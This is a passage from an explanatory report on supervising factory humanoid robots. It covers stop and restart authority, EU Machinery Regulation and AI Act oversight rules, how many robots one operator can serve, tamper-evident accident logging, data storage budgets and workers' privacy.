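Anyone may stop the robot, including people who aren't listed in the table, such as cleaners and visitors. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, but someone can lose a hand if nobody stops the robot in time. Because a legged robot may fall when it stops, staff should learn to pause it instead when nobody is in danger. If managers count stops against individual workers, people will soon become reluctant to press the button.

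Only a few people may restart the robot, because whoever does so has to know why it stopped and whether everyone has left the cell. If a machine has several start controls and operators could therefore endanger each other, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to add devices that rule this out. One solution is a reset button that requires the shift lead's badge and is placed where the whole cell is visible. The plant also needs a named deputy, or people will start lending each other the badge when the robot stops and the lead is at the other end of the hall.

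Only one person commands the robot's movements at a time. The regulation already requires this of machines with several control positions. It also lets manufacturers replace a lockable mode switch with another way of restricting certain functions to certain categories of operator, so a login can enforce the table. If the technician's connection drops during a takeover, the robot should hold still until somebody takes control. Control should not pass silently to the next person or back to the learned controller.

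*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-training system from Shanghai AI Laboratory that implements such a ranking in software. Two people supervised twelve robots. A teleoperator sat at a console with a VR headset and took over whichever robot needed help. A floor operator walked among the robots with a small wireless keyboard, triggered takeovers and put objects back in place. Each robot's software ranked a takeover above a reset and a reset above the learned controller, and it locked the robot while the floor operator rearranged the scene. In a factory, the lock that protects a person inside the cell also has to outrank a takeover, and it should not be an ordinary software state.

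Technicians have to hand over authority explicitly at shift change. For example, if robot 4 is paused with a panel half seated on the fixture, the outgoing technician names the robot, the phase of the task and any open alarms. The incoming technician repeats this and accepts on the screen. Until then, the outgoing technician remains responsible. If nobody accepts within ten minutes, the robots follow their exit plans and dock.

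*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoids that work in groups, argues that a change in authority must reach every affected robot and remain traceable to the person who approved it. It also recommends that robots attach a source, a scope and a period of validity to the information they share. A grant of authority can include the same three details. For example, it could state that shift lead C has given technician B authority over robots 1 to 5 until ten in the evening.

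### The remote supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

The regulation has two terms for people who control a mobile machine from a distance. A *driver* is responsible for the machine's movement and may guide it by remote control. A *supervisor* is responsible for watching *autonomous mobile machinery*, which has a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A humanoid that walks between a rack and a fixture probably counts as autonomous mobile machinery, even inside a fence.

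The supervisor works through a *supervisory function*, a device that delivers information and alerts and accepts limited orders. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III allows only these orders:

- stop the machine
- start the machine
- move it to a safe position and a safe state, so as to avoid causing other risks.

A technician can therefore help the robot in some of the ways described in the previous section. They can refuse a step, which amounts to a stop, and can probably approve one, which resembles a start. They can also send the robot to its dock. Typing "take the next panel", nudging the hand and driving the robot require a separate control mode, which the manufacturer has to provide with its own protective measures. The table's columns for takeovers and task changes assume that this mode exists.

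The section also says that the function may accept these orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would block even the remote stop when a camera fails. That can hardly be the purpose, since the emergency stop has to be available at all times. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the robot stop automatically when the supervisor loses the video feed.

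A robot must not be able to operate, even overnight, when its supervisory function is not active. But the regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor may look away, and the wording requires an active device more clearly than it requires a person in front of it. A tablet on an empty desk might therefore comply with the wording, but nobody would be there to receive the alerts it must give about dangerous situations that require intervention. A plant can prevent this by keeping the function active only while a supervisor is logged in, and by stopping the robot if nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time.

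Section 3.3 requires the robot's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives an order. A remote start therefore cannot override the light curtain.

### Remote driving by a supplier abroad

Robot suppliers may offer to handle difficult cases by driving the robot remotely from their own offices. The regulation does not forbid this or mention the driver's country. But remote driving goes beyond the supervisory function, so the supplier's employee counts as a driver, and the robot needs a remote-control mode that its manufacturer has designed and assessed.

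In that mode, the driver must be able to see well enough to operate the robot without endangering anyone, using cameras or other devices if direct vision isn't enough. The control unit must clearly identify which robot it controls, and the robot must respond only to the intended control units. The robot must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part fails or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Where necessary, the manufacturer must also restrict control to predetermined locations, which could rule out driving the robot from a laptop in a hotel room.

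If a supplier adds remote driving after delivery, the plant should ask whether this is a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. That depends on whether the manufacturer had planned the change and whether the new risks require additional protection.

Distance also adds delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the 9,400 km between Munich and San Francisco add at least 94 ms to a round trip, and more in practice because real connections take longer routes. With the fastest remote-driving system in the previous section, the total delay rises from 154 to at least 248 ms, and the last 10 cm of placing a panel take 5 seconds instead of 3. Data protection law also applies when the pictures leave the building, because they show the plant's workers.

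This arrangement can work for rescuing a stuck robot if the shift lead opens each session, someone on site can stop the robot, and nobody is inside the fence. It suits routine operation less well, because the plant would depend on someone it neither trains nor instructs.

### What human oversight means in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For machinery, it will take effect only through the delegated acts that the European Union's Digital Omnibus requires. The people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

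- understand its capabilities and limits well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nobody at the fixture has all five abilities. The technician can interpret a detector's score, while the associate can see that the robot is about to bend a panel. The article uses the plural "persons", so several people can share the oversight, but the plant should be able to name somebody for each ability.

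The fourth item creates a problem for the systems it is most likely to affect. A learned detector that stops the robot when it recognises a person can be a high-risk system, and disregarding its output may mean letting the robot move while the detector still signals that somebody is there. The plant should let anyone override such a detector in favour of more caution, but allow a restart after a false detection only when the shift lead has checked the cell. The delegated acts could usefully include the same rule.

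The provider may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the employer to carry out, so a buyer should check the instructions for the second kind. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the delegated acts may leave this rule out. If they do, there could be rules on how to build a machine's stop button but no AI-specific rule on who must be free to press it.

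### How many robots one person can serve

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. In a related study, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls too low. With *interaction time* for how long each contact takes, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

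fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot runs for an hour between calls and each call takes three minutes, the fan-out is (60 + 3) / 3 = 21. One operator could serve 21 robots, but only if the calls never overlapped and the operator did nothing else.

Robots do not take turns, so calls have to queue. Ten robots that each call once an hour for three minutes keep one operator busy for 30 minutes in every hour, or 50 per cent of the time. If calls arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a simple queue has an average wait of

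wait = call length × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With ρ = 0.5, the average wait is three minutes, and about one call in eleven waits longer than ten. If every call took exactly three minutes, the average would fall to a minute and a half. The simple formula also counts new calls from robots that have already stopped, which is impossible. The last column of the table corrects for this.

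| Robots per operator | Operator busy, simple queue | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait if stopped robots make no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 min | 0.7 min |
| 10 | 50% | 3 min | 1.9 min |
| 15 | 75% | 9 min | 4.2 min |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit | 8.3 min |

The wait grows much faster than the number of robots, and it also rises sharply with the length of a call. If the technician needs two extra minutes to find the right screen and understand the scene, each call takes five minutes instead of three. The average wait with ten robots then rises from 1.9 to 6.6 minutes, and the fan-out drops from 21 to 13.

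Measured values are mostly lower than 21. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found little benefit beyond about eight robots in experiments with simulated robots that searched an area, and adds that the limit depends heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. These robots did not have to balance while they waited, and nobody stood next to them.

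Estimates for learned controllers look more favourable. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that one robot, tested on four manipulation tasks, needed 21 to 45 seconds of human help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, but this is an extrapolation, and several could still call at once. Calls could also be far more frequent in a factory. With the medium alarm threshold from the earlier example, each robot called more than four times an hour. If each call took three minutes, ten robots would need more than two full-time operators.

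### One fault, ten calls

The queue calculation assumes that each robot has problems independently of the others. But ten robots with the same learned controller share its weaknesses, so a new panel supplier, a change of lighting or a bad software update can make them all fail within minutes. A crash of the supervisory function would also stop them all at once.

If all ten robots call for help at once and one operator spends three minutes on each call, the average wait is 13.5 minutes and the last robot waits 27. The robots stand still for a total of 165 minutes. A second operator cuts that total to 90 minutes and the longest wait to 12. These figures assume that each call fixes the problem. If a bad update makes each robot call seven times an hour, the calls create three and a half hours of work every hour, which would take at least four operators, an unrealistic number for ten robots.

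A fault shared by several robots therefore calls for a single decision for the whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that one command to several robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each. The shift lead can pause all ten, send them through their exit plans and ask the safety officer to approve a return to the previous software version. To recognise a shared fault, a plant could treat four or more calls in the same five-minute period as the signal to stop handling the robots one by one. With ten calls an hour, that happens by chance only about once a shift.

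Two operators should probably answer calls from a shared queue. In the simple queue model, a call waits three minutes on average if each operator serves ten robots separately, but one minute if they serve all twenty together, because one operator can answer a call while the other is busy.

Sharing may work less well for watching robots than for answering their calls. NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry trade magazine, reports that crews who controlled several drones did better when each member had their own drones than when they shared them. One explanation is that each person sharing drones thought the other was responsible, so nobody looked after some of them. A plant can combine both findings by giving each robot one named person who watches it and letting whoever is free answer its calls.

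*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites research by You and Robert, who found that strong attachment to individual robots can split a team of people and robots into smaller groups. Permanent assignment may encourage such attachment, so rotating assignments every few weeks seems an easy precaution.

### Attention and trust

People who watch for rare events notice fewer of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. A robot that fails in six of 600 cycles works correctly for about 80 minutes between failures. Supervising several robots gives a person more to do but also divides their attention. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, a research review by Wong and Seet, concludes that supervising several robots can raise workload and reduce *situation awareness*, the supervisor's grasp of what is happening. Automation reduces the workload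 but may encourage complacency.

Software can help supervisors choose which robot to attend to. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues note that as the number of robots grows, people lose the ability to tell which one needs them most. They modelled how a user chooses a robot and used the model to make the choice automatically. Simulations and a study with twelve participants showed that this can help people with a navigation task. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) ranks robots by whether they have failed, how uncertain they are and how much risk they face. Its tests used 100 simulated robots, and four real arms with two remote humans. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, the method ignores network delays and assumes that supervisors can switch between robots instantly. For a humanoid, assuming instant switching leaves out the alignment and blending that a takeover requires.

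The closest experiment to the division of labour at the fixture is *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), which used a humanoid nursing robot on a mobile base. Its 20 participants worked in pairs, one on site and one remote, and each had a primary task. When the robot failed, software chose one of them to interrupt that task and help, spreading the total recovery time between the two. That is useful for an associate and a technician who both have other work, but the participants were on average 25 years old, and a study session is much shorter than years of eight-hour shifts.

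Other studies provide even less evidence about long periods of watching. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studies when people of different skill levels step in, but with one simulated robot in a tunnel and a single intervention per mission. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studies 14 pairs of operators who directed eight robots in a construction task. It describes the danger as an "out-of-the-loop" problem in which people lose engagement, awareness and trust in the system and in each other. But its participants were directing the robots, whereas factory supervisors spend most of their time waiting.

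Measuring attention directly is still unreliable. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a study by Ali and colleagues, who used eye tracking and task behaviour to estimate whether an operator's situation awareness was high or low. Their estimates were right 74 per cent of the time in a simulated task with two robots. If a plant used such estimates to take robots off the list of an operator who seemed tired, it would often do so by mistake.

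Evidence on whether people overtrust humanoids is mixed. Liu and colleagues argue that a human-like body leads people to credit a robot with understanding it may lack. An associate might assume that a robot whose head faces her has noticed her. But *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites an experiment by Roesler and colleagues in which participants trusted a robotic arm more than a humanoid. The survey also finds that explanations do not reliably match people's trust to how well a robot works, and that trust in several humanoids at once is largely unexplored.

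A plant can run its own test for overtrust by secretly placing a marked, slightly bent panel on the rack twice a shift. Over 20 shifts, that gives 40 tests. If supervisors catch 32 of the panels, their catch rate is about 80 per cent, give or take 12 points, which is precise enough to tell them apart from supervisors who have stopped looking and catch 40 per cent. The Machinery Regulation forbids giving operators so much control information that it overloads them, which should discourage suppliers from tiling ten camera pictures on one monitor.

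### Whether to raise the number of robots

*How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (2024) gives lower labour costs and more work in less time as the usual reasons for assigning many robots to each supervisor. A humanoid that needs its own full-time supervisor saves no labour. Zhai and colleagues add that good teleoperators need weeks or months of training, so it makes sense to use them only for teleoperation. They also found that a person who sees many robots at work recognises recurring failures sooner. With two people and twelve robots, their method reached success rates of 80 to 95 per cent on four tasks. However, their aim was to train robots efficiently, and dropping test tubes in a laboratory is easier to tolerate than dropping panels in a body shop.

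The disadvantages are the longer waits, the common faults and the loss of awareness. To estimate the cost of the waits, suppose an operator costs €40 an hour. With ten robots, a second operator who shares the queue reduces the average number of stopped robots from 0.76 to 0.50, so the extra wage pays off only if a stopped robot costs more than about €150 an hour. With twenty robots, the average falls from 3.2 to 1.2, and the second operator pays off from about €20 an hour. A stopped robot that feeds a welding line can easily cost more than €150 an hour.

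The main safety question is what happens while a robot waits for its supervisor. Fan-out measures neglect as lost performance, but neglect can also be dangerous. A wheeled humanoid with its brakes on, or a legged one sitting on its dock, can wait eight minutes without harm. A legged robot balancing while holding a panel can fall at any moment, so the risk grows the longer it waits. A plant should therefore set the number of robots per person only after establishing how long each robot can safely wait, and should not give supervisors any task where someone's physical safety depends on a response within seconds.

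### Responsibility without control

Workers can end up responsible for robots they can't really control. Suppose a panel damages the fixture while the associate is on duty. According to the records, she was beside the cell and did not press stop. But if her own job fills 54 seconds of every minute, she has only six seconds a minute to watch the robot. She also can't see the detector's score and isn't allowed to change the task. Blaming her would be unfair and would leave the real cause in place.

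*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* reports the view of Verhagen and colleagues that meaningful human control requires operators to understand the robot's behaviour and remain able to intervene. For each duty in the supervision plan, the plant can check whether the person has the information, authority and time to carry it out. If any of these is missing, the duty should go to someone else or to a safety device. For example, the associate might only have to stop the robot when she happens to see a danger, while the technician monitors it.

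Moniz cites a 2009 study by Weiss and colleagues in which people were open to working with robots but preferred a remotely driven one to an autonomous humanoid, provided that the tasks of humans and robots remained clearly distinct. Although the finding long predates today's robots, it suggests that people want to know who is in control. A light on the robot would show them at a glance whether the learned controller or a named person is driving.

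The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, as well as physical contact. Much of the stress described here comes from how a plant assigns duties, and a manufacturer cannot remove it through design. The people on the rota are well placed to judge whether a duty is realistic, so the plant should let them test and change the table of rights before the robot starts regular work.

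## Recording what the robot did and why

Suppose a robot is carrying a panel to the fixture when its right hand opens. The panel falls, slides under the fence and stops half a metre from the associate. She presses the emergency stop at about the same moment. The supplier suspects the stop made the hand open. The associate is sure she pressed the button after the panel fell, and the remote technician says they weren't controlling the robot at the time. The plant's safety officer saw none of this and has to find out who is right.

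### Six questions for the investigator

The safety officer needs to know what the robot sensed, what it commanded, which software was running, who was in charge, who intervened and when, and what the safety controller did. No published standard specifies what a factory humanoid must record, but an integrator can derive a list from these questions. In the table, a *fingerprint* is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

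| Question | Data to record | How often |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot sense? | Camera pictures, touch readings, joint positions, balance sensor | Pictures 30 times a second, touch 200, joints and balance 1,000 |
| What did it command? | Instruction, planner's summary, learned controller's targets before and after the limiter, motor commands | At the rate of each layer |
| Which software was running? | Fingerprint of every model file, settings file and safety program | At start-up and at every change |
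| Who was in charge? | Control mode, person with authority, phase of the task | At every change |
| Who intervened? | Type of intervention, person, control used, reason | At every intervention |
| What did the safety controller do? | State of each button, curtain and gate, cause of each stop, times of stop demand, standstill and reset | At every change |

Recording each layer's commands separately helps locate a fault. If the learned controller's targets specified closed fingers but the measured positions show them opening, the officer should check the hand's motors and power supply. If the targets specified open fingers, the officer should check the camera images next.

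The rates need to be high because a panel falls from a height of one metre in 0.45 seconds.

A version name such as "2.3" does not fully identify the software, because someone can change a threshold or speed limit without changing the name. The list of fingerprints should therefore include the failure detector's thresholds and the calibration of whoever last drove the robot. If a controller adapts to its recent history, the recorder also has to save that history.

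People's decisions need to be recorded with the same care. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper on software agents, lists unclear human approvals among the gaps in the agents' records, along with mismatches between the action a person approved and the one the agent carried out. A robot's record should therefore include the picture the technician saw when approving a step.

The dispute about the panel depends on the order of two events, so all the data need a common time. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, which adds up to more than half a second over an eight-hour shift, longer than the panel took to fall. The computers in the cell should synchronise their clocks continually. The Precision Time Protocol, a common method in industrial networks, can keep them within a fraction of a millisecond of each other. Agreement within 2 milliseconds is enough to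 locate a hand moving at 0.5 m/s to within a millimetre.

The recorder should also keep running for about a minute after the stop, because what people do next can matter as much as the fall. It needs its own battery, since staff may disconnect the robot's.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that it would be critical to finding out why a robot had caused an accident, and so to deciding who was accountable. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) pointed out that researchers had yet to work out which data the box must record, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection.

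*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard that answers some of these questions. The box stores one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the stored data, and many about the robot's operation. Each operating record includes the time on both the box's clock and the robot's, in case they differ. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

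The draft is for social robots such as the small humanoid NAO, and its default rates are far too low for a factory. It suggests recording motor values every 2 seconds and a camera picture every 10, so the panel could fall in the gap between two records. Its example also shows how easily the order of events can get lost. A "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command eight records earlier, although the records around it are from about ten seconds later. This is probably a typing error, but an investigator of a real incident would need a sequence number in every entry to establish the order.

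A related standard grades how much a robot's records reveal. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains the need for it with accidents involving driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed what went wrong but not why. Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, published the result, known as IEEE 7001. It distinguishes five groups of people, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, and gives each a scale from 0 to 5. In the draft that led to the standard, the levels for accident investigators were cumulative:

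| Level | What the investigator gets | In the case of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot | Video of the panel falling |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | Whether the hand received a command to open |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, plus high-level decisions | Which panel and which fixture the planner had chosen |
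| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Why the planner chose them |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A replay that shows the pictures beside the commands |

Under the draft, a robot complied if it reached level 1 for any one of the five groups. A supplier could achieve this with a user manual alone, so a buyer should ask which level the robot reaches for accident investigators. Any supplier can reach level 2, but level 4 is difficult with learned controllers.

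Investigators need witnesses as well as a log. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore the exoskeleton. The investigators interviewed the volunteers and compared their accounts with the black box data. The associate at the fixture may have heard the panel scrape against something, even if no sensor registered it.

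*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a working prototype of a recorder. It stores facts such as "panel 14 is in the right hand", together with the observation behind each fact and a confidence between 0 and 1. An investigator could use it to find, for example, that the robot recorded the panel as placed on the fixture while its hand was still in the air. In tests on 103 simulated runs of a Unitree G1, replaying the stored updates reproduced the final state exactly every time. The prototype relies on other storage for images and motor data.

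### A log that shows when someone has changed it

The supplier, the plant and the associate all have a stake in what the log records. If someone changed the logged time of the emergency stop from one second after the hand opened to one second before, the stop would appear to have caused the drop. *Hash chaining* makes such changes detectable. A *hash function* calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it.

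A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the time written as a number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder.

| Entry | Event | Calculation before dividing | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, right hand opens | 0 × 31 + 104,207 | 519 |
| 2 | 10:42:08, associate presses the emergency stop | 519 × 31 + 104,208 | 657 |
| 3 | 10:43:30, shift lead resets the stop | 657 × 31 + 104,330 | 72 |

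If a forger changes the time in the second entry to 10:42:06, that entry's fingerprint becomes 655 and no longer matches the stored 657. If the forger also replaces the stored fingerprint, the third entry's fingerprint becomes 10 instead of 72. The forger then has to change every later entry as well, and anyone who wrote down 72 that morning can prove that somebody has rewritten the log.

Real systems use a much stronger function. Li's prototype applies SHA-256 to the whole entry, including its running number. Nobody is known to have found two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Chaining entries is an old method. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for software agents, traces chained time stamps back to Haber and Stornetta. It also cites Schneier and Kelsey's method for preventing an intruder from secretly altering entries made before the break-in.

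A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint or cut off the last entries. Li therefore calls the log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, and says detecting a complete replacement requires something outside the log, such as a trusted copy of the last fingerprint. The plant could send the latest fingerprint to the works council, the supplier and a time-stamping service every ten minutes. A forger could then alter only the last ten minutes of the log without being detected.

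The prototype detected all 412 corruptions that Li introduced. This shows that the software works as designed, but not that it would withstand a skilled attacker. The prototype is also slow, because it checks the entire log before adding each entry. Writing 500 entries one by one took 52 seconds, and the time grew with the square of the number of entries. If the time kept growing this way, logging one entry per second for an eight-hour shift would take about 48 hours. Li suggests fixes, such as checking only from a saved checkpoint onwards. Large data such as video need only one entry per block, with the block's fingerprint.

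### Why the recorder needs its own computer

Hash chaining protects only the entries that reach the recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not one of its goals. If the software that moves the robot's hand also writes the log, a fault can corrupt both the movement and the log, and a crash can erase the record of the most important seconds. A separate recorder should take the state of the buttons and the light curtain directly from the safety controller. It should also write an entry every second, even when nothing happens, so that a gap is obvious.

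The recorder must not be able to disturb the robot either. Winfield and van Maris's draft requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder. This matters for a balancing robot because a recorder that slowed down the balance controller could make the robot fall. But the draft allows the recorder to be software on the robot's own computer, and its checksums protect against accidental errors rather than forgery. A factory should require separate hardware and cryptographic fingerprints.

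Li's prototype cannot yet recover from a crash that interrupts the last write. That is a serious weakness in an accident recorder, because accidents often cut the power. The recorder should have a battery that lasts long enough to finish writing, and it should either survive the robot's fall or send a copy of the record to a computer outside the cell.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has two recording duties in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. Both are requirements for how the manufacturer designs the control system:

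- The *tracing log* covers data "generated in relation to an intervention" and the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine goes on the market or into service. It must be enabled for five years after the upload.
- Records of safety-related decisions are necessary only for machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where software ensures a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data on how it reached its decisions and retain them for one year after collection.

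Under the European Union's regulation, both records serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not give the associate, her lawyer or the insurer a right to see them.

The word "intervention" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this account. CENELEC defines it in the draft standard prEN 50742 as an action or event that changes software or data and so modifies or interrupts what the machine does. This covers updating the safety program but not opening a safety gate or triggering a light curtain, so by this definition the associate's emergency stop would not have to appear in the five-year log.

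The draft sets modest minimum requirements for the log. Each record must include the type of intervention and some way of putting events in order, such as a time stamp or a running counter. The machine must also record when someone deletes the log. Staff must be able to read the records, and the manufacturer should document any binary format. The log must contain at least the last intervention of each type, and each record must last at least five years. The five-year rule settles a question the regulation leaves unclear, since the regulation says that the log must be "enabled" for five years but not that anyone must keep the data that long.

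The minimum log does not have to include the name of the person who made a change. The draft requires the machine to authenticate whoever makes a change, but only its highest security level requires each person to have a unique identity. At the lower levels, a shared maintenance password might be enough, so the log could show that somebody changed a speed limit but not who. The log does not have to contain the software itself either, so the plant should archive every version separately. Otherwise, it may know in 2031 that version 2.3 was running but have no copy to test.

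The Commission's delegated acts will add further duties from the AI Act. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these acts must reflect Article 19 and the section that contains Article 12. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system after sale. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places a matching duty on employers, but it may not carry over to machinery. If it doesn't, a log on the carmaker's server could fall under neither Article 19 nor Article 26.

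These rules would provide very little information about the dropped panel. If the robot had an ordinary light curtain and a learned controller with no safety function, the law would require a record of which safety software was running and what anyone had changed in it. That would partly answer one of the officer's six questions. If a learned person detector had been part of the stop, its decisions might also be on record, but only for a year, while injury claims in Germany ordinarily remain open for at least three. OSHA has no rule requiring a robot to keep such a log, and China's planned tamper-proof identifier would identify the robot without recording what it did. The buyer would have to require the rest of the record in the purchase contract.

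### A hundred gigabytes a shift

Suppose the robot has 40 joints and four cameras, each camera producing compressed video at 5 megabits per second. For each joint, the recorder stores six signals, each read 1,000 times a second: commanded and measured position, speed, commanded and measured torque, and temperature. Each reading takes 4 bytes.

- Video: 4 × 5 Mbit/s = 20 Mbit/s, or 2.5 megabytes per second. Over 28,800 seconds, this makes 72 GB.
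- Joints: 40 × 6 × 4 bytes × 1,000 = 0.96 megabytes per second, or 27.6 GB.
- Together: about 100 GB per robot and eight-hour shift.

Ten robots that each work 500 shifts a year produce about 500 TB a year, enough to fill twenty-five 20 TB hard disks without backups. The entries needed to answer the questions about people and software take up almost no space, since 10,000 entries the size of Li's, about 634 bytes each, would take about 6 MB. A plant should keep all of these entries and save space on video and joint data instead.

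*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that aircraft recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. A car's recorder can keep so little because a crash is easy to detect and usually has a recent cause. With *event-triggered storage*, the robot's recorder works similarly, continually overwriting a temporary store and saving the minute before and the minute after each event. In the table, the events are the 35 calls per shift from the earlier failure detector example.

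| What the plant keeps | Per robot and shift | Ten robots for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 GB | 500 TB |
| Two minutes around each of 35 calls | 15 GB | 73 TB |
| The same, plus joint data at 100 readings a second for the whole shift | 17 GB | 86 TB |
| The same, plus six randomly chosen normal cycles in full | 18 GB | 91 TB |

The second row saves 85 per cent, but it misses any failure that triggers no alarm. If inspectors find a scratched panel two days later, the recorder has already overwritten the cycle that scratched it. It also misses slow causes. If a trolley knocked the head camera at nine o'clock and the robot dropped its first panel at one, the recording of the minute before the drop would show the camera in the wrong position but not how it got there.

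Without the normal cycles in the last row, the officer can see that the hand gripped the panel 3 cm from the edge but not whether it always grips there. The same recordings can also serve as test cases for new software.

A large temporary store solves more of the problem than a better trigger for choosing what to save. A 2 TB disk in each robot holds about 20 shifts in full, or ten working days at two shifts a day, so staff can still retrieve the scratched panel's cycle when the inspectors report it. The associate should also have a button that saves the last few minutes, in addition to the triggers from the failure detector and the safety controller, because she may notice something the software misses.

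### What a complete log cannot explain

Suppose the log shows that the learned controller opened the fingers while the hand was still a metre above the floor. The officer knows what happened inside the robot but not why, because the log contains only the pictures that went into the network and the targets that came out.

The 2022 draft gives the example of a small wheeled robot that turns left and records "obstacle detected" as the reason. An investigator can check this reason because two of the robot's eight infrared sensors show higher readings than the rest, and an engineer wrote the rule that connects those readings to the turn. A learned controller has no such rule to record. It can reach level 3 of the IEEE scale, but whether it can reach level 4 depends on what the assessor accepts as a reason.

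The officer can learn more by experiment. Engineers can run the recorded pictures through the same version of the network, then run them again with one thing changed, such as a reflection on the panel's edge painted out. If the fingers open in most runs with the reflection and in few without it, the reflection probably contributed. The experiment works only if the plant has kept the exact model file and its settings.

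Even then, the replay may not reproduce the action. If a controller's movements are partly random, the recorder can store the random number generator's starting value, but small differences in timing or in the graphics chip's arithmetic can still change the result. A replay that doesn't reproduce a drop therefore doesn't rule out the network as the cause. Even if the fingers stay closed in 100 replays, the true rate of opening could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 18 drops in a shift of 600 cycles.

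Compression adds another difference, because the network received the original pictures, not the stored video. Four uncompressed cameras at 1280 × 720 pixels and 30 pictures a second would produce 9.6 TB per shift, nearly a hundred times the total above. Many networks shrink the pictures first, and at 224 × 224 pixels the exact inputs for a two-minute window take about 2 GB. That is small enough to keep for the few events that involve a stop or a dropped part.

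The replay in Li's prototype reapplies the recorded changes to the recorded starting state, so it reliably shows what the robot's software had stored as true at each moment. It does not rerun the network, so it cannot show whether the network would produce the same output again.

Engineers might also ask the task planner why the robot acted as it did, since a planner based on a language model can answer in words. If it replies that it released the panel because both pins were in their holes, a reading of no contact from the fixture's pin sensor would contradict it. But a planner can give a plausible reason that nobody can check. It produces its answer in a new calculation after the event, and in a design like Figure's, the planner passes numbers rather than sentences to the controller that moves the hand. The recorder should save the planner's answers, and investigators should treat them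 as possible explanations to test with the changed-picture experiment.

### Workers' privacy and control of the data

A walking robot's head camera films everyone it passes, and ten days of full recording would show who took long breaks. The log of interventions is just as sensitive, because it can be used to rank supervisors by speed and number of stops. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing equipment that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, so a plant there has to settle early how it will handle these records.

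Yang and colleagues note that the principle of collecting no more data than necessary applies to robot logs much as it does to other AI systems. But an investigator can't know in advance which data will be necessary. A plant can reconcile the two aims by treating the data differently according to their use:

- The temporary store overwrites itself after ten working days, and nobody may search it without an event.
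- Software blurs faces in the normal cycles that the plant keeps for comparison. In the windows around a stop or a dropped part, the pictures stay unaltered, because blurring would change the network's input, but the recorder encrypts them.
- The log identifies people by a code. The works council and the personnel department each hold half of the key that links codes to names, so they have to agree before anyone can look up a name.

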